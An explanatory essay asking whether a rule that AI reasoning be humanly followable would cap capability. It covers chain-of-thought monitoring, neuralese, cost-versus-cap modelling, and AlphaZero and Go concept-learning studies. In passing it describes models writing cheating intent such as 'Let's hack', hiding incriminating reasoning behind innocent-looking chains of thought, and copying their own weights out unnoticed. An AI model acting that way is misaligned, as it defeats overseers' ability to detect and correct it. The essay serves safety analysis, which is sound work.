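# Whether requiring AI reasoning to be humanly followable limits how capable AI can become

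## What a legibility requirement asks of an AI system

A legibility requirement allows developers to build or use an AI system only if people can follow the reasoning behind what it does. Following an argument is usually easier than finding it, so an AI system that meets the requirement might still be able to out-think people. Whether it could depends on how these systems reason, what counts as following their reasoning, and who has to be able to follow it.

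### Why a language model writes its reasoning down

The systems at issue are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and runs them through a stack of layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of calculation and passes its result to the next. The last layer produces a prediction of the next token, the model adds that token to the text, and the whole stack runs again. Developers of frontier models (the most capable of their day) do not publish how many layers they use, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number at probably around 100.

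One run through the stack can do only a limited amount of sequential processing. Suppose, to take an example from the same article, that working out a plan needs 1,000 layers of processing, with each step depending on the one before. A 100-layer model cannot do this in one run, and extra computers would not help, because each step has to wait for the last. But the model can write down its intermediate results and read them on the next run. It then needs at least ten runs, with at least nine tokens to carry the work between them, and in practice far more, since a single token holds very little information. The text a model writes to itself in this way, while working towards an answer or action, is called the chain of thought. Since 2024 developers have trained models to write long chains of thought before they answer. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the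 resulting "reasoning models" solve problems that earlier models could not.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier systems, can carry out long reasoning only by writing it out as tokens. While working on a new token, the model can use numbers it computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can draw only on results from the layers below it. The top layers' results can therefore reach the bottom layers only as a written token. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* compares this to having short-term memory loss and needing to write down every thought to make progress on a maths problem.

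*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's need to write out its reasoning from people's ability to read it. The architecture guarantees that, on a hard enough task, the chain of thought contains information the model is using. The model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, but in practice models learn from vast amounts of human text to use words roughly as people do, and they use them the same way in their own reasoning. Because the need to write comes from the architecture and the readability comes from training, a developer could lose either without changing the other.

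### Reasoning that stays inside the model

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers and never writes out as text. Each thought is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can so far only partly interpret. When a model feeds these lists back to itself for further thinking, people in the field call the result neuralese. Every language model does some latent reasoning, because everything it computes in a single pass through its layers is latent. Designs differ in how much latent reasoning a model can do before it produces the next token.

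Recurrent depth increases that amount. A model with recurrent depth passes data through the same layers several times before it writes its next token. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a toy model of four layers, in which the data go round layers 2 and 3 three times:

```
Ordinary:  1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → token                    (depth 4)
Looped:    1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4 → token    (depth 8)
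```

The looped model has an effective depth of eight layers but stores only four layers' worth of parameters, which saves memory and therefore money. The gain is smaller than from eight separate layers, because repeating a layer adds computation without adding stored knowledge.

How well someone can follow the reasoning depends on the eight unseen steps between tokens, the same number as in an ordinary eight-layer model. Researchers call the length of this unseen stretch opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes it as the longest path through the computation that avoids any interpretable bottleneck, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, it grows in proportion to the number of layers, and looping the layers multiplies it.

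Looped models still need separate treatment because a developer may be able to train one mostly with a few loops and increase the number afterwards, whereas a developer who wants more real layers must run them throughout training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* makes this point but also gives a reason to be less worried. In this design, the looping happens within a single token, and nothing passes from one token to the next beyond what an ordinary transformer passes, which limits how much reasoning the model can do without writing anything down. A model that carried a private internal state from token to token would have no such limit and could in principle finish a long piece of reasoning before writing a word. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, loops only within a token, and its release drew public attention to what had been a technical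 question about architecture.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

People who ask for reasoning they can follow may mean any of several properties, and a chain of thought can have one without the others.

Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 to 4. Gibberish and reasoning in a different language from the question get 0, while text that is easy to follow and entirely in the user's language gets 4. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched into Chinese whatever language the user had written in, and such passages lower the score even if they contain every step. The scale doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a confused attempt that leads nowhere can score 4 if the reader can see what the model was trying. Emmons and colleagues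 separately score *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer without supplying any non-trivial step.

Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose someone asks a model to multiply 7 by 8 and show its working. The model can produce 56 in a single pass through its layers, so the working it writes may have played no part in producing the answer. The text would then be legible but unfaithful. Emmons and colleagues avoid easy tasks in their tests for this reason. They do not try to score faithfulness, because doing so directly would require interpreting the model's internal computation as a process of reasoning, which nobody can yet do well enough.

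Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour, or its intent to misbehave, from its observable reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it means to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves this out. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being completely faithful. Even if it omits half the computation, it still reveals the model's intent if it contains "Let's hack", a phrase that Korbak and colleagues quote from real reasoning traces. Legibility alone does not ensure monitorability, because a model could write a clear and innocent-looking chain of thought while the incriminating part stayed in its internal computation.

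The models of 2025 did very well on legibility in the narrow sense. Emmons and colleagues tested five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on hard science questions, competition mathematics and abstract puzzles. All five averaged above 97% of the maximum score for legibility and above 95% for coverage. Another language model graded them in place of a human reader, and the test included only correct answers from models under no pressure to hide anything, so the scores provide little evidence about a model that is trying to deceive. They do suggest that a requirement only for readable text would have required almost nothing that those models were not already doing.

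### Who has to be able to follow

A legibility requirement has to specify who must be able to follow the AI's reasoning. If a model proves a new theorem and a layperson must be able to follow the proof, the requirement rules out proofs as difficult as most of those human mathematicians publish, along with anything more advanced. An expert in the field can follow much more, and a team of experts with months to spend can check an argument that none of them could take in alone. A person helped by other AI systems, which might translate the proof, break it into smaller steps or point out the weak ones, can presumably get further still, but then has to trust those systems.

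Researchers have not settled on who should be able to follow an AI's reasoning. Emmons and colleagues take the reader to be the person who asked the question, with that person's language and level of expertise. They regard the result as a lower bound on monitorability in general, because an advanced AI monitor may be able to understand text that a human can't. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action or examine it more closely. Some automation of this kind is hard to do without when thousands of copies of a model write millions of pages, because, as Astral Codex Ten observes, no human staff can read it all in real time. For a large deployment, then, "people can follow it" already tends to mean that a person could follow any passage that a machine had picked out.

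### From advice to obligation

Much of the present debate goes back to a July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They argued that readable reasoning gives developers an unusual chance to catch misbehaviour before it does harm, and that developers could easily lose this chance.

The paper gives two reasons to expect the method to work. The first is necessity, because the gravest harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company unnoticed, probably take long planning, which a transformer has to write down. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even when they do not need to. The paper puts less weight on propensity, since a model might learn to override it. The argument from necessity depends on the most serious harms requiring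 difficult reasoning, and the paper leaves open whether they do.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile because several ordinary development choices could destroy it. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct results however the model reached them. With enough of this training, the written reasoning may drift away from plain English. If developers also reward the reasoning for looking harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer can have a weaker version of the same effect, because the same parts of the model may write both. A model whose architecture allows enough latent reasoning, which happens internally rather than in text, would not need to write anything down.

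The paper's recommendations are modest. Developers should build tests of monitorability, publish the results and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. The paper leaves that decision to the developer, who might go ahead with an architecture that has no monitorable chain of thought and document the choice, or accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in the model's behaviour. It warns that firm commitments to keep the chain of thought as it is could hinder better safety methods, and it does not propose a legal mandate. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak said that most policy interventions in this area involve complex trade-offs. He gave unreserved support only to measuring monitorability and using the measurements.

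Since then, some of the same people have called for a firmer commitment. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that, all else equal, developers should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until tools for interpreting a model's internals offer similar insight. By the autumn Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang wanted more than a preference. Their joint letter, quoted by Understanding AI, argues that frontier companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI had dismissed the three around the start of October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. OpenAI's own research gives their position some support. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki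 and colleagues at the company (2026) report that models are likely to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though they call the measures behind this forecast imperfect proxies. Lawmakers have meanwhile proposed other kinds of rules for these systems. The bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) include outside audits, a means of shutting systems down and standards for tracking AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced development until federal safety rules exist, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

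A binding rule on readable reasoning would fall between the audits and the ban, though people disagree about how close it would come to the ban. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* includes the claim that, in the limit, neuralese is strictly more powerful than reasoning through a chain of thought, and the observation that nobody had yet made it work at scale. If the claim is right, a rule that kept developers to written reasoning would at some point limit how capable their systems could become. That limit could be a reason to oppose the rule, or a reason to support it for those who want AI development to go more slowly.

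## When a requirement becomes a capability cap

Neuralese could be strictly more powerful than written reasoning even if legible systems have no capability ceiling. Suppose a legible system always needed twice as much compute as an unrestricted one to reach the same level. It would be less capable with the same compute, but with twice as much it could reach any level the unrestricted system could. So whether a legibility requirement limits capability depends on how the gap changes as developers use more compute. People who call such a requirement a limit may mean any of four effects.

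### Cost, delay, cap and moving gate

A rule imposes a *cost* if developers can still reach any level of capability by spending more. It imposes a *delay* if they reach the same levels later, for example because inspectors need six months with each model before its release. Extra spending may not shorten a delay of that kind.

A *cap* is a level of capability that no complying system can exceed, however much its developer spends. A *moving gate* is a limit that rises whenever people get better at reading or checking AI systems. At any given time the two look the same to a developer, because more compute raises neither. But a better tool for reading a model's internals would raise a moving gate but not a cap.

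Suppose capability can be measured as a single number, which is a considerable simplification. Let U(c) be the highest capability any system can reach with compute c, and let L(c) be the highest a legible system can reach with the same compute. Legible systems are a subset of all systems, so L(c) can equal U(c) but never exceed it.

### What a constant cost does

The simplest cost is a constant factor k:

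```
L(c) = U(c / k)
```

If k were 4, for example, a legible system with four units of compute would match an unrestricted system with one. The legible system is always behind at equal compute, but L(c) eventually passes every level that U(c) passes.

While compute is growing, a requirement that increases the compute needed also causes a delay. If developers multiply their training compute by g every year, they need ln k / ln g years to multiply it by k. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020. With k = 4, the delay is ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months, which is two doublings at 5.2 months each. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for g is 4 to 6, which puts the delay for k = 4 between about 9 and 12 months. The delay grows only with the logarithm of k, so even at k = 100 it is just under three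 years.

This calculation assumes that capability depends only on training compute. Developers also find better methods, and if legible systems benefit equally from them, they catch up sooner. Suppose better methods made each unit of compute three times as useful every year (again an illustrative number). The delay would then fall to ln 4 / ln 15 years, or about six months.

Slower growth in compute would have the opposite effect. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. If training compute grew at the same rate, needing four times the compute would mean a delay of 18 months. If compute stopped growing, legible systems would be stuck at U(c/4) for the largest c that anyone could afford. In practice, this would be hard to distinguish from a cap,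 although the rule would still allow anyone with more compute to go further.

### What a cap does

The requirement is a cap if L(c) never exceeds some level K, however large c grows. In the simplest case, the requirement has no effect on capability until the frontier reaches K, after which legible systems stop improving.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many AI benchmarks into one figure, provides a scale for describing such a cap. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The index has no maximum, so any ceiling on legible systems would not come from the index itself. If, for illustration, a legibility requirement capped systems at 190, the cap would be 40 points above GPT-5, twice the distance between the two reference models.

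If the frontier score is 167 and rises by 15 points a year, it will reach the cap of 190 in about 18 months. Those were roughly the figures in September 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166, and Epoch AI had estimated growth of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. By November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend, and the dashboard showed growth of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that score and rate, the frontier would reach the cap in about 14 months, around January 2028.

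The table below projects the November figures forward, with growth held at 14 points a year and the ten-month delay from k = 4 converted into 12 points. The last column shows a gate that starts at 190 and rises by 5 points a year as people get better at reading AI systems.

| Years from November 2026 | No rule | Cost factor of 4 | Cap at 190 | Gate at 190, rising 5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 162 | 174 | 174 |
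| 1 | 188 | 176 | 188 | 188 |
| 2 | 202 | 190 | 190 | 200 |
| 3 | 216 | 204 | 190 | 205 |
| 4 | 230 | 218 | 190 | 210 |

For the first two years, the developer is better off with the cap than with the cost. After that, the capped system stays at the same level while the system under the cost keeps improving. A system under the gate falls behind the frontier more slowly than the capped one, but still by 9 points a year once the gate binds. A gate that rose by 14 points a year or more would never bind, because it starts above the frontier.

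None of these dates deserves much confidence, because the index is an estimate. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, a score of 162, with a 90% interval of roughly three points either side. Three points is two to three months of progress. Scores also shift slightly as Epoch adds models and benchmarks.

It is also unclear what a given score means for useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two that lead the index, met the standard expected of an employee. The overall score also doesn't show differences between fields. On single-subject versions of the index, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. A legibility requirement could therefore start to limit capability in mathematics while it still made no difference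 to programming, so the cap might not have a single start date.

### Between a constant cost and a cap

The factor k need not stay constant. If it grows as systems become more capable, legible systems fall further behind every year, even if nothing caps their capability. In Epoch's figures, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that are not trained to reason before they answer. If a rule held legible systems to the slower rate, and they started level with everyone else, they would be 40 points behind after five years. If compute alone drove the difference, k would have grown from about 2.5 after one year to about 100 after five.

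(This borrows the two growth rates only for their size. The models on the faster line are the ones that write out their reasoning, so the comparison doesn't measure what legibility costs.)

Someone worried about falling behind competitors might reasonably mind slower growth more than a cap at 500, which the frontier would take about 23 years to reach at its present rate. But slower growth doesn't guarantee that systems will stay below a given level, because capability would still pass every level eventually.

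The penalty for legibility can rise with capability, so measuring it on present systems can't settle whether there is a cap. If the cap is at 190, a careful experiment on systems at 174 might find no penalty. There could therefore be a cap a year or so away even if k is close to 1 today, and there could be no cap even if k is 10. Measuring k at several levels of capability would be more informative. A steep rise would be some evidence of a cap ahead, though k would also rise steeply at first if legible systems were only improving more slowly.

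### Excluding a design and excluding a level

Suppose a law banned recurrent depth, the looped design described earlier. One could tell which systems the law excluded from how their developers had built them. Whether it also excluded a level of capability would depend on what the remaining designs could do. If an ordinary transformer could match a looped one with three times the compute, the ban would raise the compute needed by a factor of k = 3. It would cap capability only if looped designs could exceed some level that no other design could.

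L(c) is the best that any permitted design can do, so we can learn about U(c) at most from the strength of a banned design. The claim about neuralese is therefore incomplete, because even if neuralese beats written reasoning at every budget, we still need to know whether written reasoning stops improving as the budget grows.

A rule can also exclude a level of capability without mentioning any design. "People must be able to follow the reasoning" applies to every architecture, including ones nobody has thought of yet. If no system could reach a certain level through reasoning people can follow, developers who obey the rule can't reach that level with any design.

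Some rules for ordinary machines show the difference. A speed limit excludes a level directly. No driver can buy the right to go faster, and the number on the sign is the cap. (It caps how people use their cars, and manufacturers may still build cars that go much faster. A legibility requirement could similarly apply to using a system or to building it.)

Requiring every car to have a speedometer rules out designs without one and makes each car slightly more expensive. It doesn't limit how fast the fastest car can go, because that car can have a speedometer too. Supporters of legible AI often seem to imagine a similar requirement, where the system does whatever it would have done anyway and an added instrument lets people see what is going on.

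A lift that may carry only what its inspector can weigh has no stated maximum load. But if the inspector's scale stops at 500 kg, nothing heavier may travel in one piece, even if the cables could hold ten times as much. A bigger scale would raise the limit, but a stronger motor wouldn't. Some heavier loads can still qualify by being weighed in parts. A tonne of bricks can go on the scale a few at a time, but a one-tonne statue would have to be cut up. A legibility requirement resembles the speedometer rule if any system can be given a way for people to read it, and the lift rule if some systems are too complicated for anyone to read. Which rule it resembles may change as systems become more capable.

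### Effect and intention

The lift also shows the difference between two things that people confuse when they call a rule a hidden ban. A rule is a *de facto* cap if it keeps capability below some level, whatever anyone intended. It is a *disguised* cap if somebody chose it in order to limit capability and gave a different reason in public.

Requiring that people be able to follow an AI's reasoning may limit its capability as a side effect, or it may be a disguised way of imposing that limit. One way to find out a supporter's motive is to ask whether they would accept a more capable system if a new tool let people follow its reasoning. For comparison, an inspector who wants to know what is in a lift, but has only a small scale, limits what the lift can carry and would welcome a larger scale. A building owner who chose the small scale to keep statues out would find reasons to refuse the larger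 one. Supporters may well differ among themselves, and one person may have both motives.

Whether requiring AI reasoning to be humanly followable caps capability is a separate question from whether the rule's supporters want it to. A supporter could hope the rule will stop AI progress and be wrong, because tools for reading AI reasoning keep up. Another could sincerely want only transparency and still bring progress to a halt. Evidence about what supporters want therefore doesn't help settle whether the rule caps capability, and showing that it does wouldn't show that anyone has been dishonest. The rest of the argument concerns only the rule's effect.

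### The argument for a cap

The argument that a legibility requirement excludes the most capable systems can be put in four premises:

1. The rule allows a system only if people can follow the reasoning behind what it does.
2. What people can follow is bounded.
3. Above some level of capability, the best performance needs reasoning outside that bound.
4. No aid brings this reasoning back inside the bound without losing performance.

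Therefore, above that level, the rule excludes the most capable systems.

The argument depends on premise 2 more than it may seem to. Requiring a model to write down its reasoning can't cap its capability by itself, because the model could in principle write out every number it computes. This would take an enormous amount of compute and nobody could understand the result, but compute would be the only obstacle to meeting the requirement. A cap has to come from the limits of human readers. The reasoning might use concepts people don't have, or it might be too long for people to get through, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

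The argument also works only if "people" refers to the same reader throughout. Premise 2 is very plausible if "people" means one unaided person, but a rule might allow a team of experts with AI assistance, whose limit is much higher. A defense of premise 2 based on the lone reader doesn't support applying the conclusion to a rule that allows the assisted team.

As it stands, premise 3 isn't quite strong enough to establish a cap. "The best performance" could mean the best with a given amount of compute. In that case, unreadable reasoning might simply be more efficient, and a legible system could reach the same level with more compute, so the rule would raise the compute needed without capping capability. The conclusion has the same ambiguity. "The most capable systems" might mean whichever ones lead at the time, and needing four times as much compute is enough to keep legible systems out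 of that group year after year. To establish a cap, premise 3 has to be that above some level, *every* way of performing that well needs reasoning outside the bound, however much compute is available. That is considerably harder to support than the claim that unreadable reasoning is more efficient.

Premise 4 determines which of the four effects follows. Suppose the stronger form of premise 3 is true, but developers can train a system to translate its unreadable reasoning into terms people can follow, at four times the compute. Then L(c) = U(c/4), and the requirement increases the compute needed and delays capability by about 10 months, but doesn't cap it. This holds only while the compute needed for translation stays within some multiple. If translation takes four times the compute at one level of capability, a hundred times at the next, and is impossible with any finite amount beyond that,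 the requirement does cap capability.

Alternatively, suppose no such aid exists today but researchers could invent one. In this case, the moving gate, the rule holds legible systems at the current limit of what people can read, and each new tool raises that limit. The rule becomes a cap only if premise 4 covers every aid that anyone could ever build, which is a strong claim about tools that do not exist. Evidence at any given time can more easily support the weaker claim that no aid is good enough yet, but that claim supports only a gate.

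A defender of premise 4 can reply that the most promising aids are themselves AI systems. If the rule applies to them too, the explainer can be no more capable than the best legible system. It would have to make sense of reasoning by a more capable system, and it might fail for the same reasons that people do. If the rule exempts the explainer, people have to trust an account from a system whose own reasoning they can't follow, and it is doubtful that they are then following the original reasoning at all. The strength of this reply depends on whether explaining reasoning takes as much ability as producing it. If it takes less, as following an argument usually does, a legible explainer could explain the reasoning of systems more capable than itself, though there may be a limit to how much more capable they can be.

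## Reasoning that uses concepts people do not have

Even if an AI system wrote out every step of its reasoning in clear English, people could be unable to follow it if the steps depended on concepts they lack. Whether this would limit the capability of systems required to reason in ways people can follow depends on why people lack those concepts.

### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes people lack a word for a concept they could easily understand. A chess player can reach a position that would be safe if she could pass, but she has to move, and every move loses. English-speaking players borrowed the German word *Zugzwang* for this, though anyone who knows the rules can understand the idea from one sentence. If all of a system's unfamiliar concepts were like this, it could meet a legibility requirement by defining its terms, with very little extra work.

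Other concepts take practice. Few students understand the derivative from its definition alone, though many do after some weeks of examples and exercises. Until then, they can't follow an argument that relies on it. If AI systems used concepts of this kind, requiring their reasoning to be humanly followable would limit the systems less as people learned the concepts.

AI reasoning is hardest for people to follow when it relies on a pattern with no short description. Suppose the best forecast of whether a drug will damage the liver is a weighted sum of 40,000 measurements, and the weights follow no simpler pattern. A toxicologist could check any of the multiplications, but no concept she could learn would explain why one drug is dangerous and another safe. She could keep only the 20 largest terms, but the forecast would be worse.

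How much performance a forecast loses when people must understand it depends on how briefly the pattern behind it can be described. Let P(n) be the best performance possible with a description n pages long, and let N be the length of the longest description a person can learn to use. If people must understand the forecast, its performance can't exceed P(N). The requirement doesn't reduce performance if P levels off before N. If P keeps rising beyond N, the requirement caps performance in that field, because more compute may help find the best N-page description but can't improve on it. Better teaching might increase N, though presumably not without limit.

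### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for such gaps because people have studied it for centuries and programs now play it far better than they do. The program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many familiar human concepts from its internal numbers. This shows that the information is there, but not that AlphaZero uses it as people do.

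Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They included both entirely new ideas and new combinations of familiar ones, but excluded strength that comes only from faster calculation.

AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations and picks the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues compared this preferred line with a worse one from the same tree. They looked for a direction v in the network's internal numbers along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every move:

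```
minimise     |v₁| + |v₂| + ... + |vₙ|
subject to   v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)   for every move t
```

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's internal numbers after t moves of the preferred and the worse line. Minimising the sum sets most entries of v to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Each solution is a candidate for something AlphaZero's plan serves to increase. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves.

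They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. For each one, they collected other positions that fitted the same direction. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games did, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

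Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied AlphaZero's best lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

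| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. A net gain of 11 puzzles, spread across the concepts in this way, implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, so it is probably real but far less certain than the paper's figure implies.

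It is also unclear what produced the gain. Only one player tried each concept, so higher scores could reflect an easy set of final puzzles rather than learning. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, although they doubt that such experienced players are easily primed. A comparison group that studied lines for unrelated concepts would have helped to separate learning from priming, but the paper describes none.

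One of the puzzles shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5 first, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that advance, White would be lost. A strong player can follow this once someone points it out, and this grandmaster's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four. But Schut and colleagues, who published a second puzzle for the same concept, say it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. People can therefore follow the reasons for a particular move without having the general concept that led the program to it.

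Under a legibility requirement, people would have to follow an AI's reasoning, but the players in the study had to find the moves themselves, which is harder. After seeing the solution, one grandmaster called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot". The scores may therefore understate how much of AlphaZero's reasoning the players could have followed.

The filters bias the result in the opposite direction, toward concepts people can learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had been able to learn from examples. A regularity with no short description would probably have been filtered out. Still, the 97.6% isn't the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people can't learn, since many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position. A preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately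 not beyond human grasp". The evidence, from four players and 13 selected concepts, supports a more modest claim, that the best human players can probably learn some of it. The published paper calls the result a proof of concept.

### What Go players learned

Go provides evidence from many more players. In 2017 a version of the program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, three games to none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying afterwards that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". A free program based on similar methods had become available to everyone early that year.

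*Computers and chess masters* summarises what happened next. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until the program appeared, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained much more. In a natural experiment, Shin and colleagues found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The program therefore probably caused the improvement. Another study by Shin and colleagues, published in 2023, found that better decisions went together with more novel ones.

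Players could have improved in this way by learning the reasons behind moves or by memorising the moves. Go programs recommend a move and estimate who is winning, but they don't explain why. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched such a program's moves much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the program's solutions and keep using them. Playing new moves doesn't rule out memorisation, because a copied move is also new the first time a person plays it.

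Comparing openings with later play would help show whether players memorised the programs' moves or learned the reasons for them. Openings repeat, so a player can memorise good moves for them. By the middle of a game, she usually faces a position nobody has seen before, and a memorised move helps only if she knows what made it good. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a marked increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021 along with better moves, which is consistent with either explanation. It also describes players using the programs to review their games. A player who does this can try her own alternative and discover a reason by seeing how the program refutes it. Players probably memorised some moves and learned the reasons for others. The chess study is better evidence that people can learn reasons, because its final puzzles were new to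 the players.

Human Go players are still far weaker than AlphaGo Zero. According to the same article, no person has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player 1,285 points weaker can expect to win about one game in 1,600. But much of this difference may come from calculation. A person might fully understand a move they would never have found in time, so the levelling-off in playing strength doesn't show that understanding has levelled off.

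### What a language model can put into words

Unlike a Go program, a language model can reason internally with human vocabulary, and researchers have recently found evidence that it does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. Applying the lens to those numbers gives a list of words the model is ready to produce, including many it never does.

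These words affect the model's reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows *spider* before the model answers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant*, the answer changed to 6.

The researchers repeated this kind of swap on 90 two-step questions. They first divided the model's representation of the unspoken step into the part the lens could match to words and the part it couldn't. Swapping the part that matched words changed the answer to fit the swap in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which made up most of the representation, did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they held the first part fixed. For questions like these, the reasoning appears to depend on states that correspond to words.

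Those states never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. Many of the features in the remainder concern grammar and bookkeeping. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this processing to the unnoticed brain activity that adjusts a reader's posture. For example, when the model continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks each line in about the right place, although no number appears in the lens. When asked how long the lines are, it brings the number into the nameable part, and changing the number there changes the answer. So when a task requires it, the model can put into words some of what it otherwise leaves unsaid.

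The rest could still contain concepts that people lack. Every two-step question in the tests had a middle step with a familiar name, so the experiments couldn't have detected reasoning that uses a concept without one. The lens names only concepts that fit in a single token, doesn't show how they relate, and sometimes produces lists the researchers can't interpret. They also can't predict which tasks will use the nameable states.

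Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports the same core results in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. He expects the lens to miss some concepts, and he warns that the internal states of models with extensive training in latent reasoning may drift from human language. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that today's models may favour nameable states because they read and write text. If so, a model that passed long chains of internal numbers back to itself would be less likely to favour such states. The results are reassuring about how models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason, but they don't show that more capable systems will reason the same way.

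### Experts who cannot explain themselves

A critic can object that a strict legibility requirement would also disqualify human experts, who often act on judgement they can't explain. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note in their commentary that people can observe their own thinking mainly when it is slow and step-by-step. Otherwise, people often invent an explanation. In experiments on choice blindness, they give reasons for a choice they did not make. If we let people fly aircraft and perform surgery despite this, it seems arbitrary to forbid a machine to do so because nobody can follow its reasoning.

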